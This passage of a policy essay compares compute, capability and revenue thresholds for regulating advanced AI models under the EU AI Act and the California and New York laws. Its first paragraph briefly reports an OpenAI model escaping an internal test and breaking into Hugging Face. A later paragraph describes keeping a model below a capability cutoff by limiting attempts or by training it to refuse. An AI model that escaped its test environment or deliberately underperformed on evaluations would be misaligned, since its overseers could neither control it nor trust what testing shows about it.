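The law has another gap for models that developers have not released. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Whether the Act's duties covered a model at that stage is open to interpretation, regardless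 of how much compute was used to train it. The Commission's guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it may learn of a model well before the other duties clearly apply.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. Llama 3.1 405B would fall under the EU presumption but not under California's law.

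SB 53 adds a second threshold based on revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with no revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have only the first two duties.

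New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold in place of the spending test. The amendments made it easier for companies to comply with both states' laws, but they removed a provision aimed directly at distillation, which is one of the main ways to build a capable model with little compute.

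Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. Their thresholds are closer to pure rules, so a developer can be more certain whether the law applies to it, but a dangerous small model is more likely to fall outside the law.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

The EU's threshold has become over-inclusive because the standard behind it is relative. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 stops being so when better ones appear, while its training compute stays the same. Speed limits don't have this problem, because a car doing 65 mph doesn't become safer when other cars get faster. The compute behind notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 18 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders.

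Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by May 2026, according to a second-hand report, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026). The count is approximate because developers rarely publish their compute and outsiders must estimate it. But more than 30 models can't all match or exceed the most advanced ones in any useful sense. In 2025, Erben and colleagues thought the threshold already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

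The regulator would struggle to examine all the models closely. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, about one for each model in Epoch's count.

The EU threshold is also clearly under-inclusive in some cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on just 2,048 chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 competed with the best models of its time, and DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on it. R1 used about 20% of its compute for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned to predict text.

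Post-training can greatly improve a model with very little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on that test. The small model was probably less versatile than a large one, but a model can be dangerous in one area without being versatile.

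In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher", which raises the question of whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Suppose a student with 40 billion parameters trains on ten trillion tokens. Its own training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running a teacher with 400 billion active parameters once over the same amount of text adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

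Erben and colleagues would include the teacher's 8 × 10²⁴ if it guided the student directly, for example by giving a probability for each possible next token. They would exclude it if the teacher generated ordinary text that anyone could reuse, which would leave the student at only a quarter of the threshold. But the Act's preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count, so a regulator could reasonably disagree. In either case, they would not count the compute used to train the teacher, which might be 10²⁶ or more.

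Computation after release doesn't count toward the thresholds either. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering, which often improves their answers. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to produce 100,000. The model may solve a problem with 100,000 tokens that it can't solve with 1,000, but its legal status is the same.

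Finally, better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If they halved it every year, matching a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The newer model would fall below the EU's threshold despite being as capable as the older one, which would be above it.

Meyers and colleagues, writing for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), doubt for reasons like these that high training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for a model to be risky. They recommend that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, reconsider using compute as a proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project and would benefit from lighter rules, though Meyers and colleagues also argue for more sharing of information about incidents, which would not obviously benefit the two companies. Erben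 and colleagues concede much the same criticism of the proxy.

But the two groups draw different conclusions from the proxy's faults. Erben and colleagues argue that no other measure available before release works better, and that compute should only be used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. For that narrower purpose, it matters less that a model trained with little compute can match last year's leader. The threshold would fail even for that purpose if developers stopped training larger models and kept improving old ones through post-training that uses little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of that in 2025, although they admitted that a year earlier they would not have predicted how much compute would move to post-training.

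### Whether to raise the number

Everyone in the dispute agrees that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date, but whether to raise or lower it depends on which of the proxy's two kinds of error a regulator wants to correct. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while one who wants to watch only the leading developers should raise it as their training runs grow.

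The Act leans towards the second aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Its instructions for updating the thresholds are less clear. Article 51, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise them, because it makes large training runs cheaper and more common.

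Most of the pressure on the EU's threshold has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10²⁶ so that a small staff can concentrate on the leading models. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision along with a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52 of the AI Act already lets providers contest the presumption, the experts presumably wanted a more workable procedure.

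A threshold of 10²⁶ would match the American laws and free models such as Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption. It would also worsen under-inclusion, because a distilled model could be up to ten times larger before the presumption applied. The Commission would have to rely more on its power to designate models individually. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that put the threshold review among the year's priorities but moved the systemic-risk criteria used for such designations down the list.

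The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, without a new law. In California, a state department may recommend a different definition, but the legislature has to enact it. The EU's procedure should therefore adapt faster, but in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

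The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules against model providers began on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August, mostly companies it wasn't already in informal contact with. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen doesn't list any designation of a model below the compute threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a meeting of the Commission and national governments on 18 November and doesn't mention a new threshold.

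In public, the Commission has put more emphasis on enforcing the law than on revising the threshold. An outdated threshold is tolerable if officials concentrate on the models that matter, but this gives them the same kind of discretion as a trooper on a road where almost everyone speeds. They can examine a few of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP closely and leave the rest alone, and providers can't tell from the law which models officials will choose.

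An automatic update would reduce that discretion. Erben and colleagues consider keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run were 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. If a company then announced a run of 2 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and a rival's model of 10²⁶ would immediately stop being covered. Companies would have a reason to time or exaggerate their announcements, and a developer planning a six-month run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run ended. Erben and colleagues prefer continuing review by a permanent expert body, which could publish the range in which it expects the threshold to move. That would keep some of the predictability of a fixed number, provided the body resisted lobbying over each revision.

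### Capability tests and company size

Lawmakers could instead test what models can do, or regulate the companies that build them. The two alternatives have almost opposite strengths.

| What triggers the duties | Predictability | Cost of proof | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High, except near the line | Low for the developer, higher for an outside check | Under-report, distil, or stop just below |
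| Capability tests | Low until the model exists | High, since experts must test each model | Prepare the model to score below the cutoff |
| Company revenue | High | Low, from company accounts | Develop the model in a separate small company |

A compute threshold makes a case easier to prove, but by less than it seems. A provider who used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁴, and honest methods of estimating compute normally differ by that much. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance, which leaves a lot of room for smaller understatements. Regulators could check the report against electricity use, cloud companies' records or the model's test scores. However, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a developer could split the work between several cloud companies to avoid detection.

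In Gujarat, precise pollution limits had little effect until somebody paid for independent readings. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk describes make a similar complaint about the AI Act, whose most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Fines for giving the Commission misleading answers deter providers only if the Commission can detect those answers.

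Capability tests measure something closer to what lawmakers care about than training compute does. A rule based on them would cover a distilled model that performs like its teacher and exempt a weak older model that took a lot of compute to train. But someone has to choose the tests, the score that counts as dangerous and how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers largely make such choices themselves, including when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose them as decisions. A fixed threshold would also encourage bunching just below it. If the threshold were 70% on a test of hacking skill, a company could keep its model under it by allowing fewer attempts, or by training the model to refuse the relevant questions in a way that a user could later undo.

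Tests also come later than compute estimates. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but can test the model only once it exists, and by then it may already be able to do damage inside the company. So tests can replace the compute threshold as a measure of risk but not as an early warning.

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and under company-based regulation, a regulator that supervises a company's whole development programme doesn't have to decide whether an update is a new model. Erben and colleagues observe that it is becoming hard to say where one model ends and another begins, because developers update models continuously, merge them and train them on one another's output. This problem is likely to grow. The regulator can also ask about models the company uses internally and never sells.

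Revenue is a poor measure of danger. California combines it with compute because a large retailer earns far more than most AI developers. A small, well-funded laboratory could have an extremely capable model and no revenue. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, which stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary, but an independent start-up that won't sell its first model until next year would still fall below the revenue threshold.

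A regulator can use the three tests in sequence, because they cost different amounts and become available at different times. It can use compute to identify which training runs to ask about before they start, and company size to determine how much paperwork a developer should do. It could then use capability tests to decide which finished models need the strictest controls. The EU already has the legal powers to use compute and capability tests this way, through notification, rebuttal and designation. With 36 evaluators, it could thoroughly evaluate perhaps a dozen models a year if each took three people a full year, or less thoroughly evaluate the more than 30 that Epoch has counted.
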